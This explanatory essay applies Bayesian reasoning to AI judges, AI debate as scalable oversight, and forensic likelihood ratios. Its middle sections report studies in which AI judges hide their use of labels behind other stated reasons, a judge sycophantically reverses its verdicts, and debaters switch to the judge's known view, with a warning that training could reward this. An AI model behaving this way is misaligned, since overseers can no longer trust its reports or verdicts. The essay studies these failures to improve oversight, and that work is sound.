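Ben starts with a belief of 0.10 and gives clean trials a probability of 0.26. Clean trials would raise his belief to 0.31, and any other result would lower it to 0.03. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.03 ≈ 0.10, the same as his starting belief.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test language models. They took the belief a model expressed at the start of its reasoning and the one it reached later, and fitted a straight line across many questions:

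revision = M × first belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 revises its belief upwards by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from an online forum, and decided whether to accept scientific papers based on their abstracts, reviews and rebuttals. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, which are all now well behind the best models. GPT-4o inferred each belief from the model's text and may have misread some, but random misreadings of the first belief would have lowered the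 score.

A positive score shows that something is wrong, but not that a model favours evidence for its own side. Ben's calculation averages over outcomes using his own probabilities, while the fitted line averages over what actually happened. These averages match only if a reasoner's probabilities match real frequencies. An overconfident or underconfident reasoner can therefore revise predictably while treating evidence for and against a claim the same way.

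Suppose that each piece of evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, so it has a ratio of 4 one way or the other. The reasoners below all use that ratio correctly, and they treat claims they doubt as the mirror image of claims they favour:

| Reasoner | First belief | Claims at that belief that are true | Average final belief | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
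| Overconfident at the start | 0.90 | 70% | 0.87 | −0.08 |
| Too cautious at the start | 0.70 | 90% | 0.76 | +0.32 |
| Overconfident at the end | 0.80 | 80% | 0.84 | +0.12 |

The last reasoner works out the right odds and then overstates them by squaring, so 16 to 1 becomes 256 to 1. Its score is a little higher than the average He and colleagues found for contested opinions. Starting out overconfident has the opposite effect, because evidence tends to pull an exaggerated belief back towards the middle.

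In forecasting, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, but overconfidence also makes predictions less accurate, so this doesn't settle the cause. The drift does mean that the models' stated beliefs broke the rules somewhere. To test whether the models were favoring their existing opinions, researchers would have to check how well calibrated the first and last beliefs were, or give the models evidence of known strength on both sides.

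### When the answer key looks wrong

Developers often give an AI judge a reference answer and ask whether another model's answer agrees with it, much as a teaching assistant marks exams from an answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones. Each judge then graded two answers to the same question, one that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. These are the percentages that four judges graded correctly on a set of science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type:

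| Judge | With the true reference | With the false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Because half the answers matched the reference, a judge could score 50% by rejecting every one. The most common error was to reject an answer that agreed with the reference. GPT-5 mostly avoided this error and lost less than 3 points on all four sets of questions in the study.

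Several results suggest that the judges' own beliefs caused the errors. When the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, the gap almost disappeared. The gap was larger for facts that never change, which a model is likely to have learned well, than for facts that change quickly. It was also larger when the false reference named a famous person instead of an obscure one.

Step-by-step reasoning, which helped with syllogisms, sometimes made this problem worse. On the science questions with random false references, reasoning widened GPT-4o's gap from 49 points to 66. A gap that large means GPT-4o must have scored well below 50%, so it was also accepting answers that contradicted the reference. When the false reference was plausible, reasoning narrowed the gap slightly.

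These verdicts are distorted because the judges were asked whether two answers match, and that doesn't depend on which one is true. If they had been asked which answer is true, disagreeing with the reference could be a rational use of what they know. Suppose 2% of the references in an ordinary answer key are wrong, and a judge disagrees with 95% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. The key would then be wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where the judge disagrees. A developer would want to know about those cases, but won't find out if the judge marks the answer wrong without reporting that it disagrees with the key.

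### A judge's own answers

A model that grades its own work may have a similar problem, because it still holds the belief that produced the answer. *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs* distinguishes a slight preference for the model's own answers when they really are better, which it treats as tolerable, from a persistent preference that lets weaker answers through. It cites research in which models favoured their own summaries although human judges saw no difference in quality. If the human judges were right, that preference can't be rational. Other studies it describes found that models can recognise their own writing, and that those better at this tend to favour it more.

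A judge can also favor its own answers without recognizing them. A reader's comment on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests that a judge may answer the question itself and then check whether the answer it is rating agrees. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. If one judges the other this way, it will mark 68% of the answers correct. If it judges its own earlier answers, and repeats itself 95% of the time, it will mark 95% of them correct. Its own answers then score 27 percentage points higher, although both models are equally accurate.

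When a judge answers a question itself before grading, its answer is evidence about what the right answer is, so using it to grade another model can be rational. But when the judge grades its own earlier answer, the new answer mostly repeats the belief behind the earlier one, so treating their agreement as confirmation counts the same evidence twice. Comparing how often a judge approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves other models' wrong answers would distinguish this double counting from a preference for better work.

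### Labels, citations and majorities

A judge can also get its prior from the prompt. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and attached made-up labels to them. When the first of two answers to a factual question was labeled as coming from an "expert" and the second from an "unknown source", GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the first 44% of the time. Labels giving the year of writing as 2025 or 1950 had a larger effect, of 30 percentage points.

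Like appeals to authority, these labels are legitimate evidence about things the judge can't check, such as whether an explanation of a disease is correct and up to date. Stories don't need to be factually accurate, so labels should matter less for them. Dates did have a smaller effect on GPT-4o's judgments of stories (16 points) than of factual answers (30 points). But calling the author "human" instead of "unknown" had twice as large an effect for stories (14 points) as for factual answers (7 points), which is hard to defend if the judge is rating the text.

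The judges also had to give a reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned a label. So even where a label was fair evidence, a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that the judge had used it.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) propose a stricter standard called cue invariance, which requires a judge's ranking and explanation to stay the same when only the labels change. To test this, they show a judge the same summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or an impressive badge that carries no information. They report that labels and badges substantially changed what judges wrote. The standard is sensible here because a judge that has both a document and its summary can check one against the other. It would be a bad standard for medical advice that the judge can't verify, because the judge would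 have to treat a doctor and an anonymous blog alike.

Some of these effects are weaker in recent models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026 for bias, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted a judge as biased only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of verdicts changed by a cue lay entirely above 5%, after subtracting the share that changed when they repeated the same prompt. None of the five counted as biased when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, or that a famous model had written it, although the claim about popular opinion changed about 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts. Giving these claims little weight seems reasonable, because the instructions told judges to disregard names and nothing in the prompt supported the claim about popular opinion.

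Emotional language and citations still swayed the judges. They tended to decide against an answer with a citation, which made them less accurate when that answer was the better one. But the researchers had invented the citations, and some were implausible. A judge that noticed this would have reason to trust the rest of the answer less. Lukassen and colleagues accept that deciding against these answers could be sound judgment, and that only a test with real citations could show whether it was.

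### An expert's note against the judge's own checks

A judge has less reason to defer to an expert when it can check the facts itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether another AI system had completed its task. In one case, the system had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and found requirements unmet. The judge confirmed the 200 rows again but gave a score of 0.70 and failed the system.

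If the scores are probabilities, the note cut the odds of success from 99 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. That drop is rational only if the note was about 42 times as likely if the work had failed as if it had succeeded. An expert who is right 98% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, could justify it. But nothing in the note established that the expert was this reliable, and the judge had seen the rows itself. The expert might have known of some other requirement, but that possibility was only a reason to look for one and didn't justify failing the work without finding it.

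Across five sets of tasks, such notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then sided with the note. Both were also more likely to side with the note after longer investigations. Hard cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more gullible.

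The judges did respond to some features of the notes that ought to matter. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note had more effect if it came from a domain expert than from another AI judge, and more if it was worded confidently. A note with a named source but no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. The judge seems to have treated the notes as testimony and given them too much weight relative to its own checks.

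How much harm this does depends on where the notes come from. In the experiment, the note always contradicted the verdict that the judge had reached without it. These notes overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. If a judge with those rates is right 85% of the time on its own, notes that always contradict it will lower its accuracy to about 74%. But suppose the notes come from a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If the judge changes its verdicts at the same rates, its accuracy will rise to about 87.5%, because it will be wrong in most of their disagreements. The judge can't tell which case it is in unless someone tells it how often the reviewer is right.

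## Should the judge of an AI debate use what it already knows?

Unlike an expert's note, which gives a judge only one side, an AI debate has two models argue for opposite answers to a question. The judge is a person or a weaker model, and usually knows less than the debaters. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so the debater with the true answer will usually win.

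A judge who can't follow a long proof may still be able to check one line of it. If the proof contains a mistake, the opposing debater can point to the faulty line, and the judge only has to rule on that. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the formal version of this idea. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In this ideal version, the judge doesn't use its prior for the answer. Real debates often end without reaching a line the judge can check, so the judge has to weigh two cases it only partly understands.

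### Getting the answer right and measuring the debate

Suppose two models debate whether a drug is safe, and the debate, like the clean trials, should raise Ben's probability that it is safe from 0.10 to 0.31. If the developers ask him which answer is right, he should say "unsafe". If they ask what the debate added, he should say that it multiplied his odds of "safe" by 4. If the debater who defended the answer Ben picks is declared the winner, the "unsafe" debater wins even though the debate moved Ben towards "safe".

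Ben should use everything relevant he knows to reach a correct verdict, because ignoring good evidence makes him less accurate. But developers who want to measure what the debate contributed need his probability from both before and after it. Separating the verdict from the debate's contribution matters especially in training, where the winning debater receives a reward, because if the verdict includes Ben's prior, the reward depends partly on which answer the debater was assigned.

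Scores taken only after a debate can mislead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded judges' answers both before and after. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time and human judges 58%, which makes the model look like the one that debate helped. But Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 85% and the people at 41%. (The model's decline was not statistically significant.)

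### An advocate's argument is selected evidence

A debater looks for the most persuasive case for its assigned answer, so the judge has to ask how often it would find one even if that answer were false. Suppose a skilled debater finds a persuasive case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, and should raise Ada's probability only from 0.50 to 0.51. Failing to find one is stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.05/0.10, which halves her odds. If both sides produce persuasive cases, and their chances of doing so are independent given the truth, the two ratios cancel.

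Debate can improve on this if the opponent defeats cases for false claims more often than cases for true ones. Suppose it defeats 60% of the persuasive cases for false claims and 10% of those for true ones. A persuasive case that survives then has a ratio of (0.95 × 0.9)/(0.90 × 0.4), or about 2.4. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent can't efficiently refute. If the opponent defeats only 10% of the persuasive cases for false claims, the same as for true ones, the ratio falls back to 1.06.

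These figures apply to a judge who notices only whether a case is persuasive. A judge who can check a quotation or run code learns something more specific. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it. The judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models, mostly because it approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the result fits the calculation, since a judge who can't tell good objections from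 bad ones gains little by hearing them.

Human judges can also reward the wrong features. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they sided about 62% of the time with a debater whose case contained a cognitive bias. Judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases. This result is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

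### When to stop listening

If false arguments persuade someone as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the person should keep their prior. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind after reading other fringe authors, who were almost as convincing and contradicted each other. Most of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology say.

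After reading the other authors, Alexander could estimate how often a false theory would convince him, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. That estimate is specific to him and to the subject. An archaeologist might find few of these theories convincing, and Alexander says he still trusts his own reasoning on most other topics.

Nobody can correct a person who applies this policy to everything, because it protects false priors as well as true ones. Alexander notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people who grew up around believers in it. He accepts that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but says they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. An AI judge that followed this policy would reject every argument for a scientific discovery made after its training data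 ended, however good the argument. Developers can avoid choosing between trusting debaters' arguments and refusing to be persuaded by them if they test debaters on questions with known answers and measure how often they win when they are wrong.

### Judges who start with opposed beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran such a test with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. The judges said whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They then either questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or questioned a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the models could cite sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The judges gave these percentages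 of correct answers:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from an adviser, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, and the difference between them arose mainly because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. The two groups also started out almost equally accurate, so their opposed views about the pandemic didn't mean that one group was usually wrong about these claims.

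Alexander's policy would have helped people who heard an adviser argue against their first answer. They changed their minds 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of only 1.5. Because most of their first answers had been correct, 71 of these 133 changes of mind were mistakes. Under the same policy, the debate judges would have lost their 7-point gain. Having an opponent mainly protected mainstream judges from being talked out of right answers. Among these judges, debates and advisers corrected about the same share of wrong answers, 43% and 42%, but debates overturned only 13% of right answers, compared with 36% for advisers.

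Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments are a harder test, because about half the judges started with a false general belief that made the wrong answer more attractive. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably assume that a crash in 2000 happened on a test flight. Human judges who heard a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, a statistically significant gain, while those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But people who start below 50% can improve just by abandoning a misleading prior. Guessing at random would have brought the debate group to 50%, so about half of its gain doesn't require the judges to have recognised the better case.

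Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% when the model was assigned no beliefs. When judges were instructed to hold a false general belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Their instructions were to answer from the assigned perspective but revise it if they heard strong reasons, so some may have been playing a role. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information a judge lacks than when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

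### Debaters with beliefs of their own

A model assigned to argue for a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the debaters' beliefs before the debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave stable answers. The models then debated each other with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

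GPT-5-chat then compared pairs of arguments on the same question, both written by one model, with one supporting that model's own view and the other opposing it. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which. It rated the arguments against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though models won fewer debates when they argued against their own views. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's own belief might produce more elaborate text, as lying sometimes does in people, but say it is unclear whether this applies to AI.

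The judge's own beliefs could explain part of the difference. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, even as the debaters and their arguments changed. The researchers take this as a sign that its prior played a substantial role. If the models learned similar moral views from similar training data, a debater arguing for its own belief would often have been arguing for the judge's too, and would have won more often as a result. The verdicts could also have been stable because one side of each question had better arguments.

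The researchers leave open how much a judge's prior beliefs affect its ratings even when it is told to assess specific qualities such as clarity. They could test this by asking GPT-5-chat for its own answers to the 145 questions and checking whether it gives higher ratings to arguments that agree with those answers. If GPT-5-chat shares the debaters' views, a bias towards its own views wouldn't explain the results, because it rated arguments against the debaters' views higher.

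Letting debaters know the judge's beliefs creates another problem. When the researchers told models that the judge held views opposed to their own, the models often chose to defend the judge's side. They rarely abandoned their own side when they knew nothing about the judge. Developers who want the judge to use its prior therefore have a reason to hide it from the debaters, since training could otherwise reward models for guessing what the judge already thinks.

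### Judges that arguments move too easily

The opposite worry is that a judge will follow the better advocate instead of the better case. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, tested 20 configurations of AI judges on 15 real appeals that had divided the human judges. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, an advocate should win half the time if only the facts and the law matter. For two advocates who win m₁ and m₂ of n cases against each other, persuadability is

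p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

An advocate that wins 75% of the time gives a p of 0.25. Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

If the stronger advocate wins 90% of cases, that limits how accurate the judge can be. Suppose each case has a right answer, and the stronger advocate argues for it half the time. Even if that advocate wins every case in which it is on the right side, it must also win 80% of the cases in which it is on the wrong side to reach 90% overall, so the judge is right at most 60% of the time. This limit doesn't apply if a hard case has no single right answer, which Suttle and Lillis think may often be true in law. They also point out that an advocate may win by raising a good point the judge would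 have missed. Giving advocates the arguments from the original case made them slightly more successful in all eight comparisons, which suggests that content matters at least somewhat.

A judge can have low persuadability because it can't tell which of two cases is better. This seems to have been true of GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. It had the lowest average persuadability of any judge, but it reversed 58% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, and 82% when it was given an argument only for the side it had initially ruled against. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed only 11% of its verdicts when the order changed and 7% to 11% in the one-sided trials, which looks more like a judge relying on its own views. A developer who measured only how often the better advocate won could wrongly conclude that GPT-5-nano was doing the same.

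The one-sided trials also show that recording a judge's prior can change how it responds to an argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw only the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users. Some other models, including GPT-5.1, changed less often when they could see their earlier verdict. Anyone measuring an AI judge before and after a debate should therefore ask for the first probability in a separate conversation, so that the judge doesn't see that answer while reading the debate.

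### When the judge shares the debaters' beliefs

A judge that uses its own knowledge seems to provide a check on the debaters, but the check is weaker if all three learned the same mistakes. Suppose the opponent and the judge each object to 80% of a debater's false factual statements and 5% of its true ones, independently of each other. If neither objects to a statement, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 0.95²/0.2², or about 23.

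Now suppose half of the false statements come from mistakes that all three models share. None of the models will object to those, so the chance that a false statement passes both checks rises from 0.04 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52. The ratio falls to 0.95²/0.52, or about 1.7. The opponent's silence alone would have given 1.6, so the judge's check adds almost nothing. As with drug trials that all share the same flaw, more checks of this kind don't help much, because the ratio can't exceed 2.

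Different models can share mistakes too. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best small AI judges make most of the same errors, and that the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. (How to combine several judges is a question for the design of rubrics.)

Debate can still work when the judge is related to the models it judges. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 judged solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and gained as much from hearing a critic as any other judge did. The task was to work out the pattern in a logic puzzle, so the judge could check the critic's claims against the puzzle. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself and was right 69.8% of the time, while Qwen2.5-7B, from a different developer, was right 70.7%.

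Those averages could still hide shared mistakes, because they include many claims that GPT-4o could already classify correctly as true or false. Developers could run a better test by first asking the debating model each question directly and selecting the ones it gets wrong. They could then compare two judges on those questions, one from the same model family and one that is about equally accurate overall but trained on different data. If the related judge does worse, its agreement with the debaters should count for less than its overall accuracy suggests.

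## How do courts and forensic scientists separate priors from evidence?

The judge of an AI debate has to weigh the arguments and pick an answer. Criminal courts often split these two tasks. A forensic scientist reports how strongly the findings support one account of events over another, and a judge or jury combines the report with the other evidence to decide what happened.

Under the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), experts consider at least two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. They estimate how probable their findings would be under each account and report the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. They must not say how probable either account is, because that would require a prior, which depends on alibis, motives and witnesses that a scientist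 may know nothing about and has no special skill in judging.

An expert who has only one account of events can't give a likelihood ratio. A pathologist who testifies that injuries are "consistent with" a claw hammer has not said how strongly they support the use of one, since they may be just as consistent with a fall. When experts have no alternative to compare, ENFSI tells them to state that they are not reporting the value of the findings.

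The accounts also have to address the question in dispute. In one of ENFSI's examples, a man allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects many fragments from both panes on his clothes if he did. She finds two fragments, both matching the same pane. Suppose 2% of stray glass would match that pane. If the question is whether the fragments came from the window, the ratio is 1/0.02 = 50. If the question is whether he kicked the window, the amount of glass also matters. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance of finding so little glass if he kicked it, and 4% of people who were never near it have two stray fragments on their clothes. The ratio is then 0.004/(0.04 × 0.02) = 5. ENFSI considers it misleading to switch to the question about the fragments after seeing the result.

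Later rules keep the same approach. The international standard *Forensic sciences* (ISO, 2025) includes likelihood ratios among the types of opinion experts may give. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) makes a calculated ratio the preferred way to express the strength of evidence when there are enough data. Experts who rely on experience alone must say so and warn that other experts may differ.

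### The prosecutor's fallacy

People easily mistake a likelihood ratio for a probability of guilt. Suppose a burglar left a shoe print, and the suspect's shoes would certainly leave one like it. The shoes of 1 in 500 other people would too, so the likelihood ratio is 500. A prosecutor would make this mistake by telling the jury that there is a 1 in 500 chance that someone else left the print, so the suspect is 99.8% likely to have left it.

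The prosecutor has confused the probability of a match if the suspect is innocent with the probability that he is innocent if there is a match. Suppose 10,001 people, including the suspect, could have left the print, and nothing else points to any of them. About 20 of the other 10,000 would also match, so the suspect is one of about 21 people, and the probability that he left the print is about 4.8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since prior odds of 1 to 10,000 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 500 are 1 to 20. The prosecutor's 99.8% would be correct only for someone who put the probability at 50% before learning of the match.

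Experts often put the ratio into words, but this doesn't remove the problem. ENFSI offers the scale below as an illustration. The last two columns show, for two different priors, how probable the prosecution's account would be after a typical ratio from each band.

| Support | Range of ratios | Typical ratio | Prior of 1 in 10,001 | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2–10 | 5 | 0.05% | 83% |
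| Moderate | 10–100 | 50 | 0.5% | 98% |
| Moderately strong | 100–1,000 | 500 | 4.8% | 99.8% |
| Strong | 1,000–10,000 | 5,000 | 33% | 99.98% |
| Very strong | 10,000–1,000,000 | 100,000 | 91% | 99.999% |
| Extremely strong | over 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.99999% |

An account with "strong support" can therefore still be more likely false than true. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to explain in their reports that support for one account doesn't by itself make it the more likely one. ENFSI warns of the opposite mistake, reading "weak support" for one account as support for the other, although a ratio of 5 still favours the first. *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025) reviewed the existing studies and concluded that they don't show how best to prevent such misunderstandings.

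### What an examiner may know

Forensic examiners need some facts about a case, but other facts could bias them. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, uses a test from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. A fact k is relevant to the examiner's task if it changes the probability of the findings under at least one account:

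P(e|C, k) ≠ P(e|C) or P(e|¬C, k) ≠ P(e|¬C)

A fingerprint examiner may know that a print came from a curved surface, because curves distort prints, but shouldn't know that the suspect confessed. If the suspect left the print, it will resemble his finger whether or not he confessed, so the confession affects only the prior probability that he left it.

Jurors will usually hear about the confession themselves. If it also made the examiner more willing to declare a match, jurors will count it twice. This is a particular risk in the United States, where most fingerprint examiners report an "identification", an "exclusion" or an "inconclusive" result, so they must decide how much similarity is enough. Thompson fitted a signal detection model to a large test of fingerprint examiners. At the examiners' threshold, an identification had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by about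 one standard deviation would cut the ratio to about 39.

Suppose the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000 and the confession has a likelihood ratio of 20. Jurors who give the identification a ratio of 500 will put the probability of guilt at 91%. If the confession led the examiner to use the lower threshold, the correct probability is 44%.

Taking the confession into account might still make the examiner right more often, but it can make the court less accurate. Thompson calls this the "criminalist's paradox." In his simplified model of a court, which also hears from an eyewitness, lowering the examiner's thresholds by one standard deviation raised the conviction rate from 62% to 74% for guilty suspects and from 1.6% to 6.3% for innocent ones. When he counted a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the lower thresholds improved the score if 90% of suspects were guilty,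 but made it much worse if only 10% were. Thompson doubts that examiners could improve real verdicts by adjusting their thresholds, because they learn about the rest of the case mainly from police and prosecutors, who may give them a slanted picture.

Experiments suggest that context influences examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes one in which researchers showed fingerprint examiners prints they had judged before and led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Context may not explain all of these changes, because Thompson cites another study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time.

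In *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real case without telling them about the case. The original analysts had concluded that the suspect "cannot be excluded". According to Your Expert Witness' *Fallible DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom*, one of the 17 agreed, 12 excluded him, and four found the evidence inconclusive. Knowing about the case may have swayed the original analysts, but the 17 disagreed among themselves even without that knowledge.

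Examiners need to see the suspect's sample, but seeing it too early can mislead them. Someone who has just studied a suspect's fingerprint may see its features in a smudged print and then count them as evidence of a match. *Biased and Biasing* recommends linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners start with the trace from the crime scene. A handwriting expert, for example, would analyse the letters in the disputed document and record that analysis before seeing the suspect's writing, so that any later change is visible. The FBI moved towards this approach partly because an official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to its mistaken fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

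ENFSI applies a similar rule to probabilities. Before examining the items, experts should list the main possible findings and estimate how probable each would be under each account. If they already know the result, a colleague who doesn't can make the estimates. In the window case, an examiner who had written that she expected many fragments on someone who had kicked the window could not later describe two as typical.

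### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that even a careful division of labour lacks the justification its supporters claim. Bayes' rule tells jurors how to revise their beliefs using their own likelihood ratios. It doesn't tell them to use someone else's:

juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × expert's likelihood ratio

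An expert's likelihood ratio can differ from a juror's because each depends on beliefs about who else could have left the DNA. Suppose a partial DNA profile from a crime scene matches the suspect, and would match one in a million unrelated people and one in 200 brothers. An expert who considers only unrelated people reports a ratio of 1,000,000. A juror thinks that if the suspect is not the source, there is a 1% chance that his brother is. For this juror, the probability of a match if the suspect is not the source is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.000051, so the ratio is only about 20,000.

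Lund and Iyer accept that likelihood ratios can be useful, but want experts to show how much the ratio varies under different reasonable assumptions. In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (2018), Gittelson, Berger and colleagues reply that nobody expects jurors to adopt the expert's ratio automatically. The expert explains it and faces cross-examination, and jurors then accept, reject or adapt it. Gittelson and colleagues also deny that a likelihood ratio has a "true value", because it describes what a particular person knows.

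*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* gives a conflicting defence, arguing that the ratio has a true value once experts have specified the hypotheses, the relevant population and the measurements. On this view, experts should estimate that value from data and report how precise the estimate is. The paper rejects personal probabilities, which ENFSI allows if experts can justify them.

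Under either defence, the expert has to specify the alternative, which largely solves the problem of the brother. The expert can report a ratio of 1,000,000 against an unrelated person and 200 against the brother, and let jurors decide how seriously to take each possibility. Jurors who doubt the figures themselves are in a harder position, because they usually have to rely on this expert or another.

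The statistician I. J. Good argued for using the ratio. Suppose the value of evidence depends only on its probability if the claim is true, x, and its probability if the claim is false, y. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as that a coin landed heads, halves both x and y and should leave the value unchanged. The value can therefore depend only on x/y. This won't persuade someone who prefers a measure such as Z, because Good assumes that the prior doesn't matter. The argument also doesn't settle whose estimates of x and y to use.

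### What jurors must assume and ignore

Experts leave the prior to the jurors, but the law limits which prior jurors may use by requiring them to presume that a defendant is innocent. Courts don't state this presumption as a number, and a suitable one is hard to find. No evidence could ever justify a conviction if the prior were 0, while a prior of 0.5 would make it almost certain, from the shoe print alone, that the suspect left it. Treating the defendant like anyone else who could have committed the crime gives a prior of 1 in 10,001 in the shoe print example, but someone has to decide who belongs in the group.

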